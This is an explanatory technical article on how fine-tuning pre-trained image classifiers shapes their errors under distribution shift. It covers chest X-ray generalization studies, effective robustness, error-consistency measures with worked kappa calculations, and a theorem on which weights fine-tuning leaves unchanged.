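# How fine-tuning changes the errors of pre-trained image classifiers under mild and severe distribution shift

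## Pre-training, fine-tuning and two kinds of distribution shift

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and developers often build them by transfer learning. They take a network that has already learned from a large general collection of photographs (a pre-trained network) and train it further on a smaller set of labelled images for the task they want it to perform (the target task). This second stage is called fine-tuning. Transfer learning shortens training and helps when labelled images are scarce. However, some of the finished classifier's mistakes may come from its starting weights, which were fitted to quite different pictures.

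Chest X-rays are a well-studied example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network of about seven million weights pre-trained on everyday photographs, to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On new patients from Mount Sinai, it reached an AUC of 0.802. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, the AUC fell to 0.717. For a network fine-tuned on NIH X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse on a third set from Indiana, but that set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

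Part of the problem is that networks can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images, helped by details such as a metal token that technicians place in the corner. Pneumonia was also far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%), so in pooled data the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis well. Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit this by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the fine-tuned network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images but only 0.641 in Indiana. The hospital had become a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label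 in the training data but not in general.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on a chest X-ray system for Thai hospitals, describes ImageNet pre-training as common in the field and says performance often degrades at other institutions. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two networks, both pre-trained on photographs, on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from Boston, where AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 points. For collapsed lung, the network that did better at Stanford did worse in Boston. This is weak evidence that rankings change between hospitals, since the Stanford test set had only 202 images and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), with test sets of more than 25,000 images, found that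 the ranking of differently pre-trained networks stayed mostly the same from one hospital to another.

### Source-target distance and deployment shift

The X-ray example involves two changes in the data that are easy to confuse. The source-target distance is the size of the change between the pre-training data and the target task, here from everyday photographs to X-rays. The deployment shift is the change between the fine-tuning images and the images the finished classifier has to classify, here from Mount Sinai X-rays to NIH X-rays.

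Source-target distance and deployment shift can each be large while the other is small. A network pre-trained on photographs, then fine-tuned and used on X-rays from one hospital, has a large source-target distance and almost no deployment shift. A network pre-trained and fine-tuned on photographs but used on pencil sketches has a small source-target distance and a large deployment shift. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) varied the source-target distance by fine-tuning the same kind of photo-trained network on photographs, clip art, X-rays and quick line drawings. Pre-training raised accuracy most on the photographs, but it still helped on the X-rays and the drawings.

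*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the deployment shift in terms of the attributes that produce each image, which are the label and nuisance attributes such as the hospital the image came from. In this framework, the way attributes produce an image stays fixed, and a shift changes only how often attribute values occur and which ones occur together. For example, a hospital may be correlated with the disease in training but not in use, or it may be rare in the training data or missing altogether. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) similarly distinguishes in-support shifts, which change the proportions of the kinds of image already present in the fine-tuning data, from out-of-support shifts, which add new kinds.

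The amount of shift therefore depends on which hospital the new images come from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. One design, ResNet-101, scored an AUC of 0.913 on the NIH collection it was trained on, 0.895 on a Spanish collection and 0.510, close to guessing, on Stanford's. The drops in this study are often much steeper than those Zhang and colleagues found. But the two studies differ in labels and in scale (about 14,000 Stanford images after filtering, against 191,000), so the drops are not directly comparable.

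### Features, the final layer and ways of adapting a network

A classification network has two parts. All layers but the last turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features h(x). The final layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W and adds an offset b, which gives one score per class:

scores = W·h(x) + b

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn the same first-layer features, whatever the task. These features detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour, and the paper calls them general. The final layer is specific to the original task, because it gives one score for each of that task's classes, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. An ImageNet network has outputs for 1,000 classes but none for pneumonia, so a new task such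 as diagnosing pneumonia needs a new final layer.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, both those that compute h and the final layer's W and b. Linear probing keeps the features fixed and trains only the new final layer, so if the pre-trained layers give two images from different classes identical features, no choice of W can tell them apart. A zero-shot classifier is not trained on the task. For example, CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions, can convert written descriptions of the classes directly into the rows of W. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the target images. It is the usual baseline for measuring what pre-training contributes.

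Full fine-tuning can overfit when there are few target images and many weights. Yosinski and colleagues explain that practitioners therefore traditionally freeze the features in that case and train all the weights when they have plenty of images. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, full fine-tuning typically beats both linear probing and zero-shot use on images like those in the fine-tuning set. This advantage may not hold on shifted images.

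### Failure patterns

Accuracy reflects how many errors a classifier makes, while its failure pattern is the set of inputs, or groups of inputs, on which it makes them. Two classifiers that each get 90% of 1,000 images right make 100 errors each. They may fail on the same 100 images or have no errors in common, and if their errors were independent, they would share about 10. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) raises the question of whether people and machines that both score 90% make the same errors.

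Two equally accurate classifiers can make different errors because most images contain several cues that a classifier could use. For example, one X-ray classifier might use the appearance of the lungs and miss faint pneumonia. Another might rely on signs of which ward took the X-ray and miss pneumonia in patients from wards where it is rare.

In practice, different networks make many of the same errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, a measure of how often two classifiers are right or wrong together beyond what their accuracies predict, and found it to be higher between different convolutional networks than between different people. Training data seem to affect which errors a network makes more than its design does. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), retraining one design on a stylised version of ImageNet changed its errors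 more than switching to another design trained on the same images. Pre-training also changes the training data, so one would expect it to affect errors too. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from pre-trained weights differed less in which images they got wrong than a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch did.

Such overlaps should be read with caution for two reasons. First, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of more than 900 models into types and found that accuracy alone predicts the share of each type well, across designs and pre-training data. Networks of equal accuracy may therefore miss different images and still make a similar mix of mistakes. Second, an error that every network shares is quite likely to come from a wrong label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*,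 examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all of 66 classifiers get "wrong" and found that 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of the validation set overall.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on inherited errors comes from a small number of public collections.

- ImageNet is the standard pre-training set. The usual version has 1,281,167 labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes of objects and animals.
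- ImageNet-V2 is a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's own procedure, as they describe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). It looks almost the same, yet accuracy on it is lower.
- ImageNet Sketch consists of sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of some of the classes.
- ImageNet-A holds natural photographs from 200 classes, chosen because a particular network, ResNet-50, misclassified them.
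- DomainNet has 569,010 images in six styles, which *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (2025) lists as clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real and sketch.
- CheXpert is the Stanford collection, with 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Software extracted labels for 14 findings from the radiologists' reports, with some errors.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Researchers often use it for hair-colour classification, to see whether a classifier relies on other attributes of the person.

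### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A network may do well on shifted images simply because it is more accurate in general, so researchers compare it with networks that have the same accuracy on unshifted images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet networks on ImageNet-V2 against their accuracy on ImageNet. The points fell almost exactly on a line, well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for many other datasets and shifts. More training data, longer training or a different design changed both accuracies but kept a network on the same line.

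The lines are straightest after a change of scale. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so that differences near the ceiling count for more. Recht and colleagues suggested why this works. Say that image difficulties in test set k follow a normal distribution with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and that a network of skill s classifies an image of difficulty d correctly with probability Φ(s − d). Its average accuracy on the set is then

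Φ((s − μₖ) / √(1 + σₖ²))

The probit of that accuracy is linear in s for each test set, so the probits for two test sets are linearly related. The choice of curve matters little. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports ImageNet fits of R² = 0.995 with the probit, 0.996 with the similar logit, and 0.984 with plain percentages.

To compute effective robustness, one fits this line to networks trained from scratch, uses it to predict the shifted accuracy β of a network from its ordinary accuracy, and subtracts:

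effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

The difference is measured in ordinary percentage points. Taori and colleagues give a good example with two hypothetical networks. Suppose the fitted line is Φ⁻¹(shifted) = 0.8 × Φ⁻¹(ordinary) − 0.29.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 65% | +10 points |
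| B | 90% | 76% | 77% | −1 point |

Network B is more accurate on both test sets, so it is probably the better choice. But A loses much less accuracy than its ordinary accuracy would predict, and pre-training is one possible reason it differs from the networks on the line. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pre-training lifted networks off the line for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, but only moved them further along it for satellite images.

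The measure assumes a linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted images, which does not always hold. On tissue slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues saw networks with 95% ordinary accuracy score anywhere from about 50% to 95%. On ImageNet-A the line bends because its makers chose images that one network misclassified, so weaker networks score near chance and stronger ones improve steeply. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious features leave the relation curved even on the probit scale. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), enough label noise reversed it, so that networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted images. Chest X-rays have both spurious features and noisy labels, so the linear relation needs checking before the measure is applied to them.

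Effective robustness also depends on which test set is treated as the "ordinary" one. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that ImageNet is a poor reference for a model like CLIP that never trained on it. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that covered all the models' training data, CLIP's apparent advantage shrank. Even with this control, effective robustness reflects only the number of errors, so a fine-tuned network can sit exactly on the line and still fail on different images from other networks on it.

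### Inherited, repaired and introduced errors

A fine-tuned network can inherit, repair or introduce errors on a single image or a group of images. An error is inherited if the fine-tuned network makes it because of the pre-trained weights or features. It is repaired if the pre-trained model, used zero-shot or through a linear probe, gets the image wrong and the fine-tuned network gets it right. It is introduced if the pre-trained model was right and the fine-tuned network is wrong.

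Inherited mistakes are the hardest of these to identify. Every network may misclassify a blurred image, however it was trained, so finding the same mistake before and after fine-tuning is only weak evidence that it was inherited. The evidence is stronger if several networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights make the mistake and networks trained from scratch on the same target images do not. Such a mistake is also an example of negative transfer, in which pre-training harms performance on that image.

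Reliance on the hospital in the pooled X-ray data looks like an error introduced by fine-tuning, since the link between hospital and pneumonia exists only in the fine-tuning images. But features learned from photos may already respond strongly to a small bright object in a corner, which could make the metal token easier to pick up than a faint shadow on a lung. Zech and colleagues started all their pneumonia networks from ImageNet weights, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

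## Measuring whether two networks fail on the same images

Finding the same mistake in the pre-trained network would help show that a fine-tuned network inherited it, but the pre-trained network usually has no outputs for the target classes. An ImageNet network, for example, has no output for pneumonia or healthy lungs, so the class it picks for a chest X-ray is neither right nor wrong for the new task. The features that later cause errors may already be there, but nobody can count the errors until the network has the new outputs. Adding them normally means training on target images, which mixes the effects of the pre-trained features with those of the target data.

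Researchers have three main workarounds. They can put the pre-trained and the fine-tuned network on a shared set of labels, compare fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch, or plant a known feature in the pre-training data and look for its effects after fine-tuning.

### Shared labels, training from scratch and planted features

One way to get a shared label set is to merge classes. *Beyond accuracy* compared ImageNet networks with people by averaging the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each of 16 broad categories, so that every dog breed counts towards "dog". The same method would work for comparing an ImageNet network with one fine-tuned on broad object categories. Merging hides some errors, since a network that confuses two breeds counts as correct. It also cannot work for X-rays, because no combination of ImageNet classes corresponds to a disease.

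A zero-shot classifier such as CLIP can score the target classes from their names before any fine-tuning, so one can list the images it gets wrong, fine-tune it, and check each image again. However, some zero-shot errors come from badly worded class names rather than from the features. A linear probe gives any pre-trained network outputs for the target classes, but the probe is trained on the target labels, so its errors depend partly on the target data.

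Fine-tuned networks can be compared with networks trained from scratch without using predictions from the pre-trained network. The aim is to find mistakes that fine-tuned networks make and scratch networks do not. The comparison requires several networks of each kind, because even two runs of the same training procedure give slightly different errors. The main difficulty is that networks trained from scratch are often less accurate, so part of their disagreement with fine-tuned networks comes from failing more often, regardless of what the pre-trained weights contributed.

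Planting a feature gives the most direct evidence about causes. For example, a researcher could add a small yellow square to every pre-training photograph of a dog, fine-tune the network on images without squares, then add squares to the test images and count how many predictions change. A control network, pre-trained on the same photographs without squares and fine-tuned in the same way, shows how many predictions change even when a network has never seen the squares in training. Since only the pre-training data differ, any consistent extra effect in the first network is inherited. However, a planted feature is usually simple and strongly tied to a label, so this method can prove that inheritance happens but is a poor guide to how many ordinary errors are inherited.

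### Expected agreement and error consistency

The first two workarounds need a measure of how much two networks' errors overlap. The simplest, called observed agreement or prediction similarity, is the share of test images on which both networks are right or both are wrong. On its own it is misleading, because two accurate networks agree on most images however much their errors overlap. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* gives the example of two classifiers, each 95% accurate, that agree on 90% of images even if they never fail on the same one.

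It is therefore necessary to work out how much agreement to expect by chance. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two accuracies. If the errors are independent, both networks are right on a share a₁a₂ of the images and both are wrong on a share (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). An image cannot be in both groups, so the shares add up:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the largest amount that could lie beyond it. It is an application of Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people who rate the same items:

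κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the networks are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as independent networks would, and a negative κ means they agree less often.

If two classifiers each make 100 errors on 1,000 images, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share 10 errors, each makes 90 errors alone, so they agree on 820 images and κ is 0. If they share 55 errors, they agree on 910 images, and κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. If they share no errors, κ is only slightly negative, at −0.11.

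Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a more intuitive interpretation of κ for two classifiers of equal accuracy. If one classifier copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some share of the images, and on the rest is right at random with probability equal to its accuracy, then κ equals the share it copies.

*Beyond accuracy* measured κ on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network whose design imitates the primate visual system.

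κ treats all wrong answers alike, which is a weakness for studying inheritance. If one network labels a drawing of a barn "house" and another labels it "church", they count as agreeing. κ would be the same if both answered "church", even though that would be better evidence of a common cause.

### Image difficulty, accuracy gaps and noise

κ can be positive simply because some images are harder than others, even if the two networks have nothing in common beyond the test images. Suppose two networks share no weights, features or training data, but both classify the same 80% of the images correctly and have an even chance on each of the rest. Each network is then 90% accurate. Both fail on 5% of the images (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), where independent errors would give 1%, so κ is 0.44. Wrong labels in the test set can also raise κ in this way.

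Networks normally agree well above chance. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet networks. The networks agreed on 85% of images on average, against 62% for independent errors, which gives a κ of roughly 0.6. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* found that even networks trained without labels made many of the same errors as networks trained with them. It is therefore more useful to compare a pair's κ with that of other pairs than with zero.

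The same problem arises in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of CLIP. It started from the images that CLIP got wrong before fine-tuning and tested two partial versions of the fine-tuned network. One kept the fine-tuning changes only in some of the attention weights (the parts that combine information from different areas of the image), and the other only in the layers between the attention steps. On aircraft photographs, both versions corrected the same 25.0% of the original errors, compared with about 13.6% expected if their corrections were independent. On satellite images, they both corrected the same 81.4%, only 4.5 percentage points more than expected. The overlap was larger than expected in all five settings. As the paper warns, image difficulty can contribute to this excess, because almost any useful change will repair the easy errors.

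Unequal accuracy causes a different problem by limiting how high κ can go. If one network is 90% accurate and another 70%, they must disagree on at least 20% of the images. Their expected agreement is 0.66 and their highest possible agreement is 0.80, so κ cannot exceed 0.14 / 0.34 = 0.41, even if the weaker network fails on every image that the stronger one gets wrong. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the two classifiers is perfect. They recommend comparing classifiers of similar accuracy where possible.

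They also show that κ is noisy. They repeatedly resample the test images with replacement, recompute κ each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. For a true κ of 0.5 and 400 images, the interval is about 0.2 wide. When they apply the method to published comparisons, many of the reported differences between vision networks are not statistically significant. The highest κ between two convolutional networks in *Beyond accuracy*, 0.793, comes from only 160 images. Resampling the images does not measure how much κ would change with retraining, so a comparison of training methods also needs repeated training runs.

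### Fine-tuned and scratch networks on clip art

Neyshabur and colleagues compared fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks with ones trained from scratch. On the clip-art images in DomainNet, which show 345 classes of object, they counted the mistakes that two networks shared and the mistakes that only one made. They compared a fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch, two fine-tuned networks with each other, and two networks trained from scratch with each other. All the fine-tuned networks started from the same ImageNet weights.

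The images that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while those that only the network trained from scratch got wrong included many easy ones. The paper attributes this to pre-trained weights acting as a stronger prior, which makes it harder for the network to adapt to the new images.

The paper reports counts but not κ, which has to be calculated from them in a few steps. The appendix describes each single-network count as the number of images that only that network classified correctly. However, the ratios printed next to the clip-art counts match only if each count is the number of images that only that network misclassified. For example, 521 / (521 + 3,263) gives the stated 0.138 for the share of the fine-tuned network's errors that the scratch network does not make. The fine-tuned network then has 3,784 errors and the scratch network 6,203. Given the stated accuracies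 of 74.32% and 57.91%, both totals imply a test set of about 14,736 images.

The fine-tuned and scratch networks disagree on 521 + 2,940 = 3,461 images, or 23.5%, so their observed agreement is 0.765. Their expected agreement is 0.7432 × 0.5791 + 0.2568 × 0.4209 = 0.538. This gives κ = (0.765 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.49. The same steps give the other rows.

| Pair of networks | Only first wrong | Only second wrong | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
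|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and scratch | 521 | 2,940 | 3,263 | 0.765 | 0.538 | 0.49 |
| Two fine-tuned | 619 | 584 | 3,165 | 0.918 | 0.619 | 0.79 |
| Two scratch | 787 | 844 | 5,359 | 0.889 | 0.513 | 0.77 |

The starting point changes which images fail, since κ is much lower for the mixed pair. But κ is only slightly higher for the two fine-tuned networks (0.79) than for the two scratch networks (0.77), even though the scratch networks started from different random weights. That difference is about what we would expect from the choice of test images alone. With only one pair of each kind, another training run could also easily reverse the order.

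Much of the low κ for the mixed pair comes from the 16.4-point difference in accuracy between its two networks, which limits κ to about 0.64. The measured 0.49 is 76% of that maximum. The two fine-tuned networks reach 79% of their own maximum and the two scratch networks 78%, so the three pairs are almost the same on this scale. Pre-training mostly removed errors, and there is little sign that it replaced them with different ones. The scratch network also makes 86% of the fine-tuned network's 3,784 errors, and the second fine-tuned network makes 84% of them.

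This lopsided pattern is common when one network is better than another. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) measured how often a weaker ImageNet network is right where a stronger one is wrong, and found that this happens less often the more accurate the stronger network is. In the clip-art test, it happens on only 3.5% of images, compared with the 14.9% expected if the two networks' errors were independent. The split between 521 and 2,940 may therefore reflect better accuracy in general rather than anything particular to ImageNet weights.

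The 521 images that the fine-tuned network gets wrong and the network trained from scratch gets right may include inherited errors. But a second network fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights corrects 619 of the first one's errors, so repeating the fine-tuning removes at least as many errors as training from scratch does. Some of the 521 errors probably recur across fine-tuning runs, since Neyshabur and colleagues report that a second fine-tuned network gave very similar examples. Counts for pairs of networks cannot show how many recur. Measuring that would require following each image across several fine-tuned networks and several trained from scratch.

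The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) uses the share of images that exactly one of two networks gets right, and found that this share grows as the training methods become more different, ranging from a new random start to a different pre-training dataset. For the clip-art networks, the share is 23% for the mixed pair, 8% for the fine-tuned pair and 11% for the scratch pair. This measure makes the two networks in the mixed pair look very different because it does not correct for accuracy.

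*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the rate of joint failure by the rate expected if errors were independent. On the clip-art counts, this ratio is 3.3 for two fine-tuned networks, 2.1 for two scratch networks and 2.0 for the mixed pair. By this measure, the fine-tuned networks look much more alike than the scratch networks, whereas κ showed almost no difference. This is partly because the ratio can reach higher values when errors are rare. Its maximum is about 3.9 for the fine-tuned pair and 2.4 for the other two. It would help if papers that compare failures published the raw counts, so that readers could check whether a result holds under a different measure.

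On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, Neyshabur and colleagues report a smaller accuracy gap between fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch, less than three points for each of five findings. For all five, two fine-tuned networks disagreed on fewer X-rays than two networks trained from scratch or one of each did. This suggests that shared pre-trained weights make errors more alike on X-rays. However, the error counts do not match the accuracies printed beside them, so only the direction of this result is usable.

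### Pre-training on photographs or on medical images

If pre-trained weights strongly determine which images a network gets wrong, then two networks with very different pre-training should make different mistakes after fine-tuning. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested this with two ResNet-50s, one pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a similarly sized collection of radiology images. They fine-tuned both on seven medical tasks. Five use radiology images, and the other two use photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of lymph node tissue.

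They fine-tuned each network in two ways, either training all the weights at once or training the new final layer first and then all the weights. They also trained networks from scratch. Each result is an average over five splits of the data. Where the patients were known, no patient had images in both the training and test sets. The table gives the AUCs.

| Task | Images | ImageNet, all at once | ImageNet, final layer first | RadImageNet, all at once | RadImageNet, final layer first | Scratch |
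|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 480 | 0.649 | 0.678 | 0.627 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Mammograms | 3,568 | 0.754 | 0.773 | 0.743 | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| Knee MRI | 5,222 | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| Chest X-rays | 5,856 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| Lymph node tissue | 10,000 | 0.929 | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.832 |
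| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.958 |

ImageNet pre-training gave the highest AUC on six of the seven tasks, although the differences on the knee and chest images are tiny and the thyroid results vary a lot between splits. The advantage is clearest on the lymph node tissue task, which is not a radiology task.

This contradicts the study that introduced RadImageNet, which found that RadImageNet beat ImageNet. Juodelyte and colleagues traced at least some of the conflict to training settings. On the part of the thyroid data that the earlier study used, that study's settings gave an AUC of 0.854 for RadImageNet and 0.817 for ImageNet. With a smaller learning rate and up to 200 passes through the data instead of 30, the AUC was 0.859 for RadImageNet and 0.876 for ImageNet. The results vary too much between splits for either ranking to be secure, and Juodelyte and colleagues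 do not claim that ImageNet is the better source in general.

Next, they compared the two networks' features layer by layer using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted combinations of one network's features that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the other's. Training on the same images made the two networks' features less similar, leaving them about as far apart as those of a fine-tuned network and an untrained one. The paper suggests that one or both networks may have memorised the target images, since earlier work found that networks that memorise end up further apart than networks that generalise.

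The networks' predictions did not show the same pattern as their features. After fine-tuning, the two networks were right and wrong on the same images more often than independent networks of the same accuracy would be. This held on average for all seven tasks. They also agreed more than they had before fine-tuning, but that comparison is hard to interpret because neither network has meaningful outputs for the new classes until it has trained on them.

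Two networks that use the same strategy should make the same errors, but the same errors do not prove that they use the same strategy, because different features can lead to similar errors. *Beyond accuracy* illustrates this with two sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different steps.

Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that the networks make the same mistakes because they were fine-tuned on the same target data, or because they learned the same misleading cues from those data, such as a mark that often appears next to a tumour. These explanations overlap, since the cues come from the shared data. If the networks merely fail on the same hard images, there may be little to fix. But if they rely on the same cue, both could fail badly at a hospital where the cue is absent, and choosing different pre-training data would not help.

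Shared target data seems sufficient to explain the result. In the clip-art experiment, two networks trained from scratch had a κ of 0.77, and hard or mislabelled images would produce some agreement between any two networks. The misleading cues are plausible in medical images, but the study did not test for them. One could check whether the shared errors are concentrated in images where a suspected cue points to the wrong diagnosis. One could also remove or insert the cue and see whether both networks change their answers.

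The study also trained networks from scratch, but it compared their AUCs rather than their mistakes. If a scratch network agreed with the ImageNet network as often as the RadImageNet network did, this would suggest that pre-training has little influence on which images fail. If it agreed less often, the two kinds of pre-training may share something that affects errors. The smallest tasks would not help much to decide this, because the thyroid test sets have only about 72 images each, far too few to measure agreement precisely.

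### Networks that share a pre-trained model

Some studies look for shared failures among different classifiers built on one pre-trained model. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained a small new layer on top of each of eight pre-trained image networks for each of four image collections. Pre-trained networks that led to many errors on one collection tended to do so on the others. For example, two VGG networks had fewer errors than two ResNets on all four. The paper presents this as errors spreading from the pre-trained model to the classifiers built on it. But the collections share no images, so the result concerns how many errors each classifier makes, not which images it gets wrong. The same pattern would appear if some pre-trained networks simply had more useful features than others.

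In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) used κ to study how one network's behaviour carries over to another, although without fine-tuning. They trained a simple 50-layer network on ImageNet while pushing its features, layer by layer, towards those of a guide network. One copy's guide was a ResNet and the other's was a vision transformer, a newer design based on attention. After training, the κ between the two copies was about the same as the κ between their guides. They concluded that each copy had taken on some of its guide's tendencies.

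This way of looking for inheritance does not require a network and its guide to be equally accurate. But it is indirect, because the errors of two copies can overlap as much as those of their guides even if the copies and guides fail on different images. Accuracy was also very low. With the trained ResNet as its guide, the simple network had the correct class among its five best guesses for only 7.5% of images, compared with 89% for the ResNet. At that level, nearly all the agreement between the copies comes from images that both get wrong, and κ depends on the few images that either gets right.

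Bommasani and colleagues test the effect of fine-tuning more directly. They expected that classifiers for different tasks would fail the same people more often if they shared a pre-trained model, but sharing a model did not always have this effect. How developers adapted the model mattered a great deal. With both CLIP and a language model, the classifiers consistently shared more failures after linear probing than after fine-tuning. This is what one would expect if some of the shared failures come from the pre-trained features, because only linear probing leaves the classifiers with identical features.

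## What fine-tuning changes in a network and what it leaves in place

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but the network usually keeps much of what it learned in pre-training, because gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts it only in response to patterns in the fine-tuning images. If those images never vary in some respect, training provides no signal to change how the network responds to that variation. The pre-trained response can then affect predictions on images that do vary in that respect. This can be proved exactly for very simple classifiers, and the proof is a useful starting point for deep networks, where it holds only in part.

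### The orthogonal-component theorem

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove the result for logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and a single layer. An input x is a list of d numbers, its label y is +1 or −1, and the score is w·x, where w is the list of weights. A positive score predicts +1. Training minimises the logistic loss, summed over the fine-tuning data:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

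The theorem has two assumptions. The fine-tuning inputs must all lie in a subspace S with fewer than d dimensions, so that at least one direction is missing from them. The loss must also have a minimum, which some finite w attains. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate, started from any weights w₀, then ends at

final weights = w* + (the part of w₀ orthogonal to S)

Here w* lies in S and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The part of the starting weights inside S has no effect on the result, and fine-tuning leaves the part orthogonal to S unchanged.

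The proof rests on the direction of the gradient, which is

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

This is a sum of fine-tuning inputs, each multiplied by a number, so every training step lies inside S and the orthogonal part of w never moves. The orthogonal part does not influence the steps either, because for any x in S the score w·x depends only on the part of w inside S. Training from w₀ therefore follows the same path as training from the part of w₀ inside S, shifted by a constant. Within S the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has a single minimum, w*, and gradient descent reaches it. (The paper's appendix prints the gradient without its minus sign but then adds it where one would normally subtract, so the steps come out right.)

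The assumption that a minimum exists rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. With such data, larger weights always lower the loss, so the part of w inside S keeps growing. The orthogonal part stays fixed, but it matters less and less for inputs that also have a component in S.

### An example with two weights

Suppose there are four fine-tuning inputs, all equal to (1, 0), and three are positive and one is negative. The second coordinate is always 0, so the second weight gets no gradient. The loss depends only on the first weight:

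L = 3 log(1 + exp(−w₁)) + log(1 + exp(w₁))

The loss is lowest where exp(w₁) = 3, so w₁ ends at ln 3, or about 1.099. The predicted probability is then 75%, which equals the share of positive examples.

If a pre-trained network starts at (5, 2) and a randomly initialized one starts at (0.3, −0.1), the first step with a learning rate of 1 moves the first weight from 5 to 4.03 in the pre-trained network and from 0.3 to 1.00 in the random one. In both networks, the first weight then continues to 1.099, while the second weight stays at its starting value.

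| Start | End | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (1.099, 2) | 1.099 | −0.901 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | (1.099, −0.1) | 1.099 | 1.199 |

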